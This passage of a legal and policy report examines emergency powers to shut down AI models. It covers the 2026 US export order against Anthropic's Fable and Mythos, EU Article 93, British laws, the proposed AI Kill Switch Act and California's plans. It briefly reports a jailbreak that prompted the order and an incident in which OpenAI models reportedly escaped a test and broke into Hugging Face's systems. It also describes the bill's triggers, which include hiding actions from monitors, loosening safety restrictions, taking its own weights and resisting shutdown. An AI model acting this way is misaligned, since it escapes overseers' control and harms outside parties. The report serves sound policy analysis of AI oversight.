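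Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order. BIS can therefore use its export power to pressure a developer to join a process that the president's order describes as voluntary.

### Whether using a model is an export

The letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security, the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor exports to China. Lutnick's letter, as quoted by News Times (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, "until further notice".

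The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main statute behind these controls. The letter cited a section of the act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on exports for military-intelligence use by specified countries, including Russia and China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the second citation odd, because the order covered foreign nationals from every country and identified no military-intelligence use.

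When a user types a question to Fable, Anthropic's servers send back an answer, but the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on the servers. American export rules can cover a transfer inside the country, because they treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. But in 2016 BIS explained that merely having potential access to a technology does not count as a release. It has also classified cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

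The government could answer that access lets a competitor copy the model through distillation, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review finds a weakness in this argument, because the rules exclude the machine-readable form of an ordinary program from deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code.

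Rozenshtein suggests another legal argument for the order. The rules define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might fit that definition if they helped someone build hacking tools. That could justify restricting dangerous answers. It is harder to justify a ban on every answer, including recipes and tax advice, unless the safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The parties disagreed about whether they were. Rozenshtein also notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered such use.

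On balance, the department's legal position looks weak for ordinary users and much stronger for Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the model weights. Some of those employees are among the people best placed to repair the safeguards, so applying the power to them was one of its least helpful uses, even though it had the clearest legal basis.

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick to explain his authority. They asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technology, and who could decide to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and said the law did not require such a review.

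Legion LegalTech, which War on the Rocks identifies as an Anthropic customer, filed the first lawsuit on 23 June. It argued that remote access is not a release of technology and that the models' outputs are informational materials, which another trade statute protects from some controls. The department lifted the controls a week later, apparently before any court had ruled. A court may now see no need to rule on these arguments, in which case the next company to receive such a letter would face the same uncertainty.

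### Getting the models back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they spent two weeks in talks with several agencies. The company wanted to show that it had already dealt with the problem, but CAISI and the National Security Agency judged its first changes inadequate, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. It also says CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the order is harder to explain, although strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

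Mythos came back first, while Fable stayed under the original order. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos for organisations on an attached list, for their foreign employees and for Anthropic's own. Semafor reported that the list had more than 100 US institutions on it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

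Lutnick's letter of 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fable returned to users worldwide the next day, but Anthropic still offered Mythos only to approved American organisations while it discussed wider access with the government. The remaining limits on Mythos therefore seem to rest on an understanding between Anthropic and the government rather than a licence requirement. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick recorded that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

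Anthropic could have turned the models back on within hours, but persuading the government to agree took 18 days. Slow reversal raises the threshold for acting, as it did with the hospital network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shutdown does one unit of harm a day and that stopping a real threat prevents 20 units. If officials can check the evidence and reverse a mistake in two days, they should act when the chance of a real threat is above 2/22, or about 9%. If reversal takes 18 days, the threshold rises to 18/38, or about 47%. Lutnick's letter had no expiry date, whereas even India's rules for internet shutdowns limit each order to 15 days.

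### What users lost

Anthropic said Fable was deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but it had been on the market for only three days, so most of them must have been people who could have used it rather than people who had. Software companies that had built Fable into their products lost it without notice. Vercel, which gives developers access to many models through one service, told customers it did not know if or when Fable would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*.

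Organisations that had been using Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems lost access for two weeks, and foreign organisations lost it for longer. If the government was right that these models are exceptionally good at finding flaws, this was a serious loss for defenders. Both the loss and the danger were smaller if Anthropic was right that other models could do what Amazon had shown. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, which also limited the damage.

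Allied governments discovered that an American official could cut off their access without consulting them. The European Commission said the episode underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty.

### What the order tests

The order shows that a US cabinet secretary can get a leading AI model switched off within a day. Lutnick did not need Trump's signature, so he could legally have sent the letter even if the president had been under anaesthetic. Because the regulations give the power to BIS, a more junior official could probably have sent it if Lutnick had been unavailable.

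The case does not show whether anybody would use it in that situation. Trump was available and reportedly gave the instruction, so the case did not test pre-delegation, and it offers no evidence of how a commerce secretary would behave alone with a company worth nearly a trillion dollars disputing the facts.

The order also worked because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled and chose to comply before arguing. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A letter to one of them could stop further distribution but would not affect copies already downloaded. An export licence requirement also still lets a company run a model internally with American staff, so it would be little use if the danger came from the model's behaviour inside the company. Congress has not passed a law specifically for shutting down AI models, although legislators have proposed one,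 the AI Kill Switch Act.

### Europe's Article 93

The European Union does have a purpose-built power. Article 93 of its AI Act, which became law in 2024, lets the European Commission, where "necessary and appropriate", ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A general-purpose model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks, as Fable and Mythos can.

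The article uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office does the day-to-day work, and no head of government has to approve.

The act sets out a gradual process. A panel of independent scientists may alert the AI Office to a risk. The office can then demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself. Before making a request, it may open a "structured dialogue" in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Anthropic and the Commerce Department reached a broadly similar agreement in June, but only after the models had been taken offline.

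The act sets no overall deadline for these steps. A provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, so an ordinary case would take at least two weeks and probably months. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The article expressly requires an evaluation before the Commission orders measures to reduce a systemic risk (broadly, one that could do large-scale harm across the EU). It sets no such condition for withdrawal, so a fast withdrawal appears legally possible, though a provider would surely challenge it.

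Article 93 did not apply until 2 August 2026, so the Commission could not have used it in June. Requests under Article 93 concern the European market and would not stop Americans from using a model. A provider would still have to separate European users from the rest, but this is easier than sorting people by nationality because a user's location can be roughly determined from their internet address.

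### Britain's borrowed powers

Britain has no equivalent of Article 93, so ministers would have to adapt laws written for other purposes.

The Export Control Act 2002 and the orders made under it require a British company to get a licence before sending controlled software or technology abroad, including electronically. The government can also tell an exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence because of a suspected military use in an embargoed country or a link to weapons of mass destruction. This power resembles an "is informed" letter but covers less. Britain has no general rule on deemed exports, but it controls some domestic transfers connected with weapons of mass destruction. The government could probably stop a British developer from sending a model's weights to a hostile state, but it would struggle to use these rules to withdraw a chatbot from public use.

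Section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 lets a secretary of state direct Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend an electronic communications network or service to protect public safety or national security. The company may object afterwards. Parliament wrote the section for businesses that carry signals, so it probably doesn't cover an AI model that answers questions. A minister might be able to use it against a data centre's connection, but that would also cut off everything else in the building.

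The broadest power is in Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It allows emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption to health services, energy and communications. Regulations can prohibit specified activities, which could include running a particular model in Britain. The government can make them only if they are urgently needed and proportionate, and existing law is too slow or too weak.

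The monarch normally makes these regulations on ministers' advice, through a formal order. If arranging that would cause serious delay, the prime minister or any secretary of state may make them alone. Parliament gave them this power in advance, and a secretary of state does not have to try to reach the prime minister before using it. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both houses approve, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

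Ministers did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic. They might be quicker to use it if an AI system were disabling hospitals. But officials would have to draft the regulations during the emergency, and a company running the model from servers in another country could ignore them.

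## Proposed laws for emergency AI shutdowns

The June order against Fable and Mythos relied on an export law. Six weeks later, on 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which would create a power designed for emergency AI shutdowns (Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). In November, California's government published a plan for a similar state power.

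### Who could act under the federal bill

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to restrict or stop an AI system. The secretary would act through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The president has no part in the procedure, so the secretary would have standing authority.

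The company would carry out the order itself because the department would have no access to developers' servers and no shutdown switch of its own, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The bill would therefore require companies to keep the technical means to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut the model down completely.

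The bill covers AI systems built with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. It applies to any company that operates such a system or a product containing one, offers the technology to outsiders through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

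These thresholds spare small firms but leave gaps. A company that earned $400 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would stay outside the law until January 2028. A laboratory that kept its only powerful model for internal use would also be exempt. The secretary's authority would probably extend to an unreleased model at a company that already sells others, because the company would qualify through its public products and the definition of a covered system depends only on what the computing power would cost.

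Coverage would also shrink as computing gets cheaper. If cloud prices halved, a model that needed $150 million of computing power would fall below the threshold without becoming any less dangerous. The secretary would have to update the definitions every year, which would give the department a chance to fix this.

### What counts as an incident

The secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind of covered incident is conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

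The other kinds do not require any damage. Somebody or something may have interfered with a lawful shutdown instruction, or the system may have hidden its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring program. The last kind is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include a system that disobeys instructions while connected to critical infrastructure, loosens its own safety restrictions or gets access to its own weights without permission.

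The trigger is therefore much more sensitive than the casualty figure suggests. An agent that hid a single step of its work from a monitor would arguably meet it. To prevent overreaction, the bill would let the secretary order only what suits the nature and immediacy of the incident, which for one hidden step might mean suspending one account.

But the incident must already have happened. Suppose a criminal is using a model to prepare an attack on a water company's control system, and the model is complying. Nobody has been hurt yet and the model has concealed nothing. On the more natural reading, the model has not escaped anyone's control and the secretary would have to wait for the attack, although the secretary might argue that the developer never intended the criminal's goal. The jailbreak behind the June order would probably fall outside the bill for similar reasons, even though Nairametrics'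 *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports that Lieu gave Fable and Mythos as one of his reasons for proposing the bill.

Another part of the bill does cover action before an incident. When writing the rules on shutdown capability, the secretary must consider requiring a graduated set of measures for use when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. A company might first slow the model down or give it less computing power. It might then disable one ability, or move the services that depend on the model to an earlier version, before suspending the model or shutting it down. The secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

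That part covers the tools companies must keep, while the emergency power has a separate, later trigger. Companies would be able to respond to a credible risk, but the secretary would have no clear power to make them do so. This looks like an oversight. The clause on lawsuits lets the government sue over a violation that "has occurred, is occurring, or is about to occur", and using the same words in the emergency clause would fix the problem.

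The secretary might also hear about an incident too late, because companies would have 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it. If the secretary learns on day 15 that an agent has been hiding its actions, a shutdown would still be possible, but the agent may already have finished what it was doing.

### Incidents that begin in a test

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults, and testers often try to make a model hide its abilities or resist being switched off. Without the exclusion, every successful test could count as an incident, which would give companies a reason to test less.

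A breach in July 2026 may have helped the bill's sponsors attract attention, but it probably did not shape the wording. OpenAI models escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nairametrics describes the bill as a direct response, but the text that Lieu published has a printing date of 13 July, eight days before the public disclosure that Nairametrics reports.

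If the bill had been law, OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the whole episode took place during structured testing, because the evaluation was still running when the models attacked. The government could have answered that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that the models had left theirs once they were inside another company's servers. The government's reading is more sensible, but the bill does not define "other structured testing" or require it to be in a controlled environment.

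An order would stay in force during a legal dispute, so the ambiguity would do most of its harm before it was issued. An official who is unsure of the law may hesitate, as NORAD's commanders did on 11 September. A better exclusion would cover a test only while its effects stay inside systems whose owners have agreed to the test.

### If someone cannot be reached

An order would involve four officials: the secretary, the CISA director and the two people the secretary must consult. The bill has no provision for any of them being out of contact. If the secretary were healthy but unreachable, the bill would have the same gap as the government's intrusion-prevention power.

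Unlike the law on intrusion prevention, this bill does not forbid delegation. The Homeland Security Act, which the bill would amend, generally lets the secretary delegate functions to the department's officers. The secretary could therefore authorise the CISA director in advance to issue shutdown orders, either at any time or only when the secretary could not be reached.

The duty to consult is harder to work around because both people the secretary must consult belong to other parts of the government. The secretary would not need their consent, but the bill does not set a time after which the secretary may go ahead without consulting them. If each of the four officials could be reached in time on 90% of occasions, independently of the others, all four could be reached on only 66%. Requiring the secretary only to try to consult, and to inform afterwards anyone who was missed, would keep most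 of the benefit of their advice and remove most of the delay.

### Penalties, appeals and the missing end date

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and the records of its activity, warn users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. It would also have to report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline.

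After giving notice and a chance to be heard, the department could fine a company up to $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders and up to $2 million a day for other violations. At the $20 million maximum, a company that earns $500 million a year from its models would lose a year's revenue in 25 days. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it might prefer to keep the model running and pay the fine. The attorney general could also ask a federal court to enforce the law, which would probably worry a large company more than the fine.

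A clause about minor faults weakens the penalties by excusing violations caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, the clause would let a company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency avoid any fine by repairing it four weeks later.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, during which the order would remain in force. The secretary would then have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that used its full 48 hours would therefore have a decision within a week of the order. It would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit to review the order.

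Because silence counts as refusal, an order stays in force even if the office is too overwhelmed to answer a petition, but the secretary can also turn a company down without giving a reason. The same officials would handle the order and the petition, so the court would be the first independent body to review the case. Only the company would have these rights, so a hospital that had built the model into its work could not use them.

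Orders under the bill do not expire, and the secretary does not have to review them or lift them once the danger has passed. If a company repairs the fault on day 70, the deadlines for petitioning the secretary (day 2) and going to court (day 60) have already passed. The company might have a remedy under general administrative law, but the bill provides none. If orders lapsed after two weeks unless the secretary renewed them with reasons, each renewal would give the company a new decision to challenge.

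### California's consultation

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. He returned to the subject on 18 September 2026 with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which told the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to state law by 16 November. Among the ideas to study was a stricter measure, a compulsory "kill switch" for the most advanced models that independent organisations would check regularly. The order did not give any official the power to use a kill switch.

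Anthropic and OpenAI replied with different ideas about who should decide on a shutdown, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026). Anthropic proposed letting the state attorney general ask a court to suspend a model temporarily once an independent review had confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. The suspension could cover internal use and further development as well as public use, so it would apply inside the laboratory, where the federal bill does not.

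OpenAI wanted the law to make developers build shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises. It argued that there is no universal shutdown button, because one emergency might require stopping a training run and another might require isolating an agent or cutting its network access. It also wanted to divide the duties among developers, cloud providers and the businesses that use models, according to what each controls.

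Anthropic's plan would require a judge to rule before a shutdown, which protects companies well but takes time. Courts can issue temporary orders within hours, but the independent review has to come first and could take much longer. OpenAI's plan would leave the decision with the company, whose staff have the most information and the quickest access to the controls. The public would then depend on the company to admit during an emergency that its product had gone wrong.

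### California's report

The Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes giving the state a more direct power than either company suggested. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing Anadolu Agency, officials could halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately and remain in force while a court reviewed it, unless the developer won a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the immediate danger had passed.

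Unlike the federal bill, this trigger covers a disaster that is about to happen, so California could act sooner than the federal government. However, the disaster may have to be larger than the federal bill requires. CalMatters, a news organisation that covers California's government, reports that state law defines a catastrophic risk as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. If the legislature kept that definition, a threat to 20 people might not be enough unless humans were also losing control of the model.

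Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that words like "emergency" require judgment, which whoever holds the power will have to exercise under pressure. The objection is fair, but numerical thresholds do not remove the need for judgment. Officials can count deaths and losses only after they happen, so anyone who acts before then must rely on an estimate. A law can still require specific evidence, such as signs of danger from both the developer's records and an independent source.

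The state's power would be a last resort. CalMatters reports that it would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* that the state could also step in when a company is unable to act. The difference matters in the first hour, when a company may not have refused to act because its executives are asleep. In June, officials needed about 75 minutes to get Anthropic's chief executive on the telephone. A bill could treat a failure to respond within a stated number of minutes as a refusal.

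It is less clear who would give the order. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the press release announcing the report, assigns the authority to "the state", and CalMatters refers to "state officials". Neither names a post. The governor's Office of Emergency Services is used to working around the clock, but the report proposes that it investigate every shutdown afterwards, so it would be investigating its own orders. The attorney general would be more independent of the governor but has less experience of running an emergency. If the governor held the power, the law would also need to name a deputy for times when the governor could not be reached.

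California would also give officials earlier warning. Al Bayan reports that companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a serious safety incident, and 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent. They would have to prepare containment plans with their cloud providers, and independent testers would check whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers. Even so, according to the report, nobody can easily stop a model already running on independent servers elsewhere.

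Federal and California shutdown powers could apply to the same company. Either government could stop a model alone, but a model that both had stopped could return only when both agreed. Unless the two laws required officials to coordinate, lifting both shutdowns would take as long as the slower government needed.

### Other proposals

American legislators have also proposed the AI Emergency Button Act. On 19 November 2026, House members Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. Bureau of AI says it includes targeted emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That trigger, like California's, would let officials act before damage occurs. Jacobs said the bill would set a floor and let states adopt stronger protections, so the problem of overlapping orders would remain.

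In Britain, a proposed amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add an emergency power over AI. The bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, extends security duties to large data centres and lets a secretary of state give regulated companies directions on national security grounds. The bill is a more natural starting point for such a power than the telecommunications and export laws that ministers would otherwise have to adapt. But a direction to a British data centre, like emergency regulations, could not stop a model running abroad.

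### Where the proposals stood

None of the American proposals had become law by late November 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, though its sponsors could reintroduce it. California's legislators can propose bills from 7 December. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom as governor in January, told CalMatters that he would move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law".

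| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's report | Anthropic's proposal to California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of homeland security, through the CISA director | State officials, post to be settled | A court, at the attorney general's request |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | Independently confirmed risk of catastrophic harm |
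| Permitted acts | Proportionate action, up to full shutdown | Least restrictive measure that works, up to full shutdown | Suspension of public use, internal use or development |
| Who must be consulted or involved | Commerce secretary and director of national intelligence | The company has the first duty to act | Independent reviewers |
| Duration | No end date | Until the imminent danger has passed | Temporary |
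| Challenge | Petition within 48 hours, reply within five days, court review within 60 days | Court review after the order takes effect | Court decides before the suspension |
| Status in December 2026 | Introduced in July, not law | Recommendation awaiting a bill | Submission to the state, not a bill |

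## Checks against abuse of emergency authority

The federal bill and California's plan list several ways to stop an AI model but cover officials' misuse of that power in less detail. An official might use emergency authority for another purpose, keep it after the emergency ends, or falsely claim that the leader was unreachable. Each of these abuses needs its own checks, any of which can fail.

| Abuse | Check before the act | Check during it | Check afterwards |
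|---|---|---|---|
| Using the power for another purpose | List the permitted acts and purposes. Fails if the wording is vague. | Require written reasons that a court can examine. Fails if judges defer or the order ends first. | Hold a public inquiry. Fails if the file stays secret or colleagues run the inquiry, as on India's review committees. |
| Keeping the power too long | Set an end date. Fails if the official can issue a new order. | Make renewal depend on somebody else. Fails if renewal becomes a habit. | Have an auditor confirm that the measures have stopped. Fails if nobody acts on the finding. |
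| Falsely claiming the leader was unreachable | Name the channels and the person who must place the calls. Fails if the caller works for the holder. | Log every attempt automatically and keep calling. Fails if the holder can edit the log. | Compare the log with the leader's own records. Fails if the leader supports the lie. |

The last failure, in which a leader and a subordinate both pretend that the leader could not be reached, is easy to overlook. A president who wants to punish a company without answering for it might welcome a subordinate's claim that the president was unreachable. Comparing the two offices' telephone records would expose a subordinate who lied alone, but not two offices that had agreed on a story.

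President Trump's 2019 declaration of a national emergency was a clearer case of using a power for another purpose. He declared it to pay for a border wall after Congress had given him much less money than he wanted. Goitein (2025) points out in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that no sudden crisis had occurred at the border. The law required an emergency but did not define the term.

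### Britain's seven-day limit

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets a senior minister make emergency regulations without the monarch to avoid serious delay. *Part 2 Emergency powers* of the act defines serious delay as one that might cause serious damage or seriously obstruct efforts to prevent it. The minister must begin the regulations with a statement that the delay would have been serious and that the measures are proportionate.

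This makes a lie easier to prove later, but only the minister has to be satisfied that the statement is true. The act does not require any record of an attempt to arrange the monarch's order.

The minister must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable. They lapse unless both houses approve them within seven days, counting the day they are laid as the first. Regulations laid on a Wednesday, for example, lapse at the end of the following Tuesday without approval. If Parliament is not due to sit within five days, it must return early. Parliament can also amend or cancel the regulations before their 30-day limit runs out.

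Ministers also cannot use the act to conscript people, ban strikes or amend the Human Rights Act. But they can make new regulations when earlier ones lapse, even if Parliament has just refused to approve the old ones. Parliament would soon vote on the new regulations too, so this loophole is better suited to gaining a few weeks than to governing indefinitely.

The act's strict conditions also do little good if ministers can use a less restricted power instead. They imposed England's Covid-19 lockdowns under a 1984 public health law rather than the act. A UK Parliament committee found that most of the new pandemic laws were secondary legislation, which often took effect without Parliament's prior approval, and that the urgency did not always justify this. It wanted fast-tracked regulations to have an end date by default.

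### Surveillance first, a judge within a week

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 relies on judges to check emergency wiretaps. The government normally needs an order from a special court before it taps the telephone of a suspected foreign agent in the United States. If there is no time to get one, the attorney general can authorise the tap immediately, but must inform a judge of the court at the time and apply for an order within seven days. The deputy attorney general can also authorise the tap, so the power does not depend on reaching one person.

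If the judge refuses to approve the wiretap, it must stop, and the government generally cannot use what it learned. The main exception covers threats of death or serious injury. An attorney general who abuses the power therefore risks losing the evidence. A similar penalty for suspending an AI model would be harder to design, because a judge cannot undo the interruption to users.

The court usually hears only from the government, in secret, and it rejects few applications. Congress has also extended the deadline for applying to the court after an emergency tap begins, from 24 hours in 1978 to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008. A careful application takes time to write, but a mistaken tap can now run seven times as long as in 1978 before a judge has to consider it.

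### Sixty days of war

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president who sends forces into hostilities without a declaration of war to report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must withdraw the forces within 60 days of the report or its due date, whichever is earlier, unless Congress authorises the operation, extends the deadline or cannot meet because of an attack on the country. The president can take another 30 days by certifying that the forces need the time to withdraw safely, so an unauthorised operation should end within about 92 days.

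The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit applies without a vote by Congress, but it runs only if there are "hostilities", and in practice the president's lawyers decide what that means. American aircraft were still taking part in the war in Libya when the limit passed in May 2011. The Obama administration argued that the operation did not amount to hostilities, because it involved no ground troops and little risk of American casualties or escalation. Courts have usually declined to settle such disputes. A time limit is safer if it starts from something that isn't open to interpretation, such as the time printed on an order.

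### Forty-eight emergencies

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 after a Senate committee found four old emergencies still in force. One of them was Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933, according to Little, a writer for the History Channel. The act requires a president to specify which laws he will use, and an emergency ends after a year unless he publishes a notice continuing it, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains.

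Presidents now routinely renew national emergencies. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number in force in early 2026 at 48. The oldest is President Carter's emergency over Iran, from November 1979. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that Trump declared another on 27 August, about foreign equipment in the power grid, which would bring the total to 49 if none of the others has ended since.

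In September Trump renewed the national emergency over the 9/11 attacks for the 25th straight year. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* quotes Julie Myers Wood, a former senior Treasury official, who wrote of the accompanying sanctions order that renewal continued because "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic."

Even a missed deadline may have no effect. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* notes that a separate Iran emergency, from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late. The president continued it anyway. Two others, from 1980 and 2020, seem never to have been renewed or formally ended.

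The number of emergencies somewhat exaggerates the problem, because most are used to freeze foreigners' property or restrict trade. Goitein found surprisingly little abuse of the domestic powers before 2019. Somin (2026) is harsher, arguing in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* that presidents have too often tried to turn emergency powers into blank checks.

Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but it has mostly ignored this duty. It has also lost its best tool, a provision in the original act that let both houses end an emergency by majority vote without the president's agreement. After a Supreme Court ruling in 1983 on similar provisions, Congress replaced it with a resolution that the president can veto. Both houses voted to end the border emergency in 2019, but Trump vetoed the resolution and Congress lacked the two-thirds majorities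 to override him.

A British minister needs a majority in both houses of Parliament to keep emergency regulations in force for more than about a week, while an American president can keep an emergency going for years with the support of just over a third of one house of Congress.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed making emergency powers harder to renew the longer they last. He was writing about terrorism and the mass detentions that might follow an attack. The executive could act alone for one week if the legislature was sitting and two if it was not. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would need 60% of the votes, the following two 70%, and every further extension 80%. In a chamber of 100, any 21 members could therefore end the emergency after six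 or seven months by voting against an extension.

A government that will soon need its opponents' votes has a reason to use its powers mildly, but also to hide its mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to all documents. After the emergency, an inquiry led by the opposition would have to report publicly within a year.

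Ackerman took some inspiration from ancient Rome, where the consuls could appoint a dictator for up to six months but could not appoint themselves. Rome had about ninety dictators in three centuries, and he notes that none overstayed their term. He thought it impractical to replace a modern leader in this way. But the rule against self-appointment suits pre-delegation well, because the person who certifies that the leader cannot be reached should not gain the power.

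Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge (2004), also law professors, objected in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* that Ackerman left it unclear which powers the government would gain in an emergency. They also criticised him for treating an emergency as separate from ordinary constitutional law. They thought courts and legislators needed to remember how they had once justified a wrong, and that this separation would encourage them to forget.

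Another objection, from Posner and Vermeule, is that legal scholars often describe officials as self-interested and then propose reforms that only public-spirited officials would adopt. If politicians are as eager to exploit a panic as Ackerman feared, they have little reason to give their opponents a veto. Vermeule criticised Ackerman's plan specifically in *Self-Defeating Proposals*. The objection is weaker before an emergency, when the governing party does not know whether it will be in power during the next one.

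Requiring rising majorities could also let a minority end a necessary measure because it wanted a concession on something else. The scheme is too slow to restrain a 24-hour order, which would expire before the first vote. It would be more useful against a series of such orders.

### Gross and open law-breaking

Oren Gross, another law professor, proposed that in an extreme case officials should break the law if they believe it necessary, and say so openly. The public, through legislators, courts or elections, would then ratify the act or hold the official responsible. An official who cannot predict the outcome should hesitate to act without a very good reason. The law also stays unchanged, so emergency powers do not gradually become ordinary ones.

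In 1861, Abraham Lincoln enlarged the army and navy without authority while Congress was away. He then told Congress that he had taken these measures, "whether strictly legal or not", in the hope that it would approve them. Congress approved them that August, but the country was by then at war, and refusing would have meant disbanding troops during the fighting.

Ackerman thought this approach dangerous, because officials who treat lawlessness as a virtue may stir up more fear to keep their power. Borosage's *Para-Legal Authority and Its Perils* describes how US executive branch lawyers used later ratification as a standard argument for acting without legislative authority. An official who expects approval has much less to fear. Ratification also depends on officials being candid about what they did, and much emergency action is secret.

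When a leader cannot be reached, an official who openly breaks the law still needs other people to obey. When Germany's defence minister said he would order an unlawful shoot-down, some pilots said they would refuse. An AI company's lawyers would probably also refuse an official who admitted having no power to suspend its model.

Gross's approach is most useful for emergencies that nobody foresaw, since no grant of authority can cover them all. When a government can foresee an emergency, it is better to make the order lawful in advance and still require openness and ratification, as Gross does.

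### Liability, logs and drills

American courts once held officials personally liable even when they were following orders. In 1799 a navy captain seized a Danish ship under presidential instructions that went further than the statute allowed. The Supreme Court ruled in 1804 that he personally owed damages, and Congress later reimbursed him. Officials today have much more protection because immunity blocks many lawsuits against them, and since 1988 the federal government has replaced its employees as the defendant in most ordinary injury claims. A president can also pardon federal crimes.

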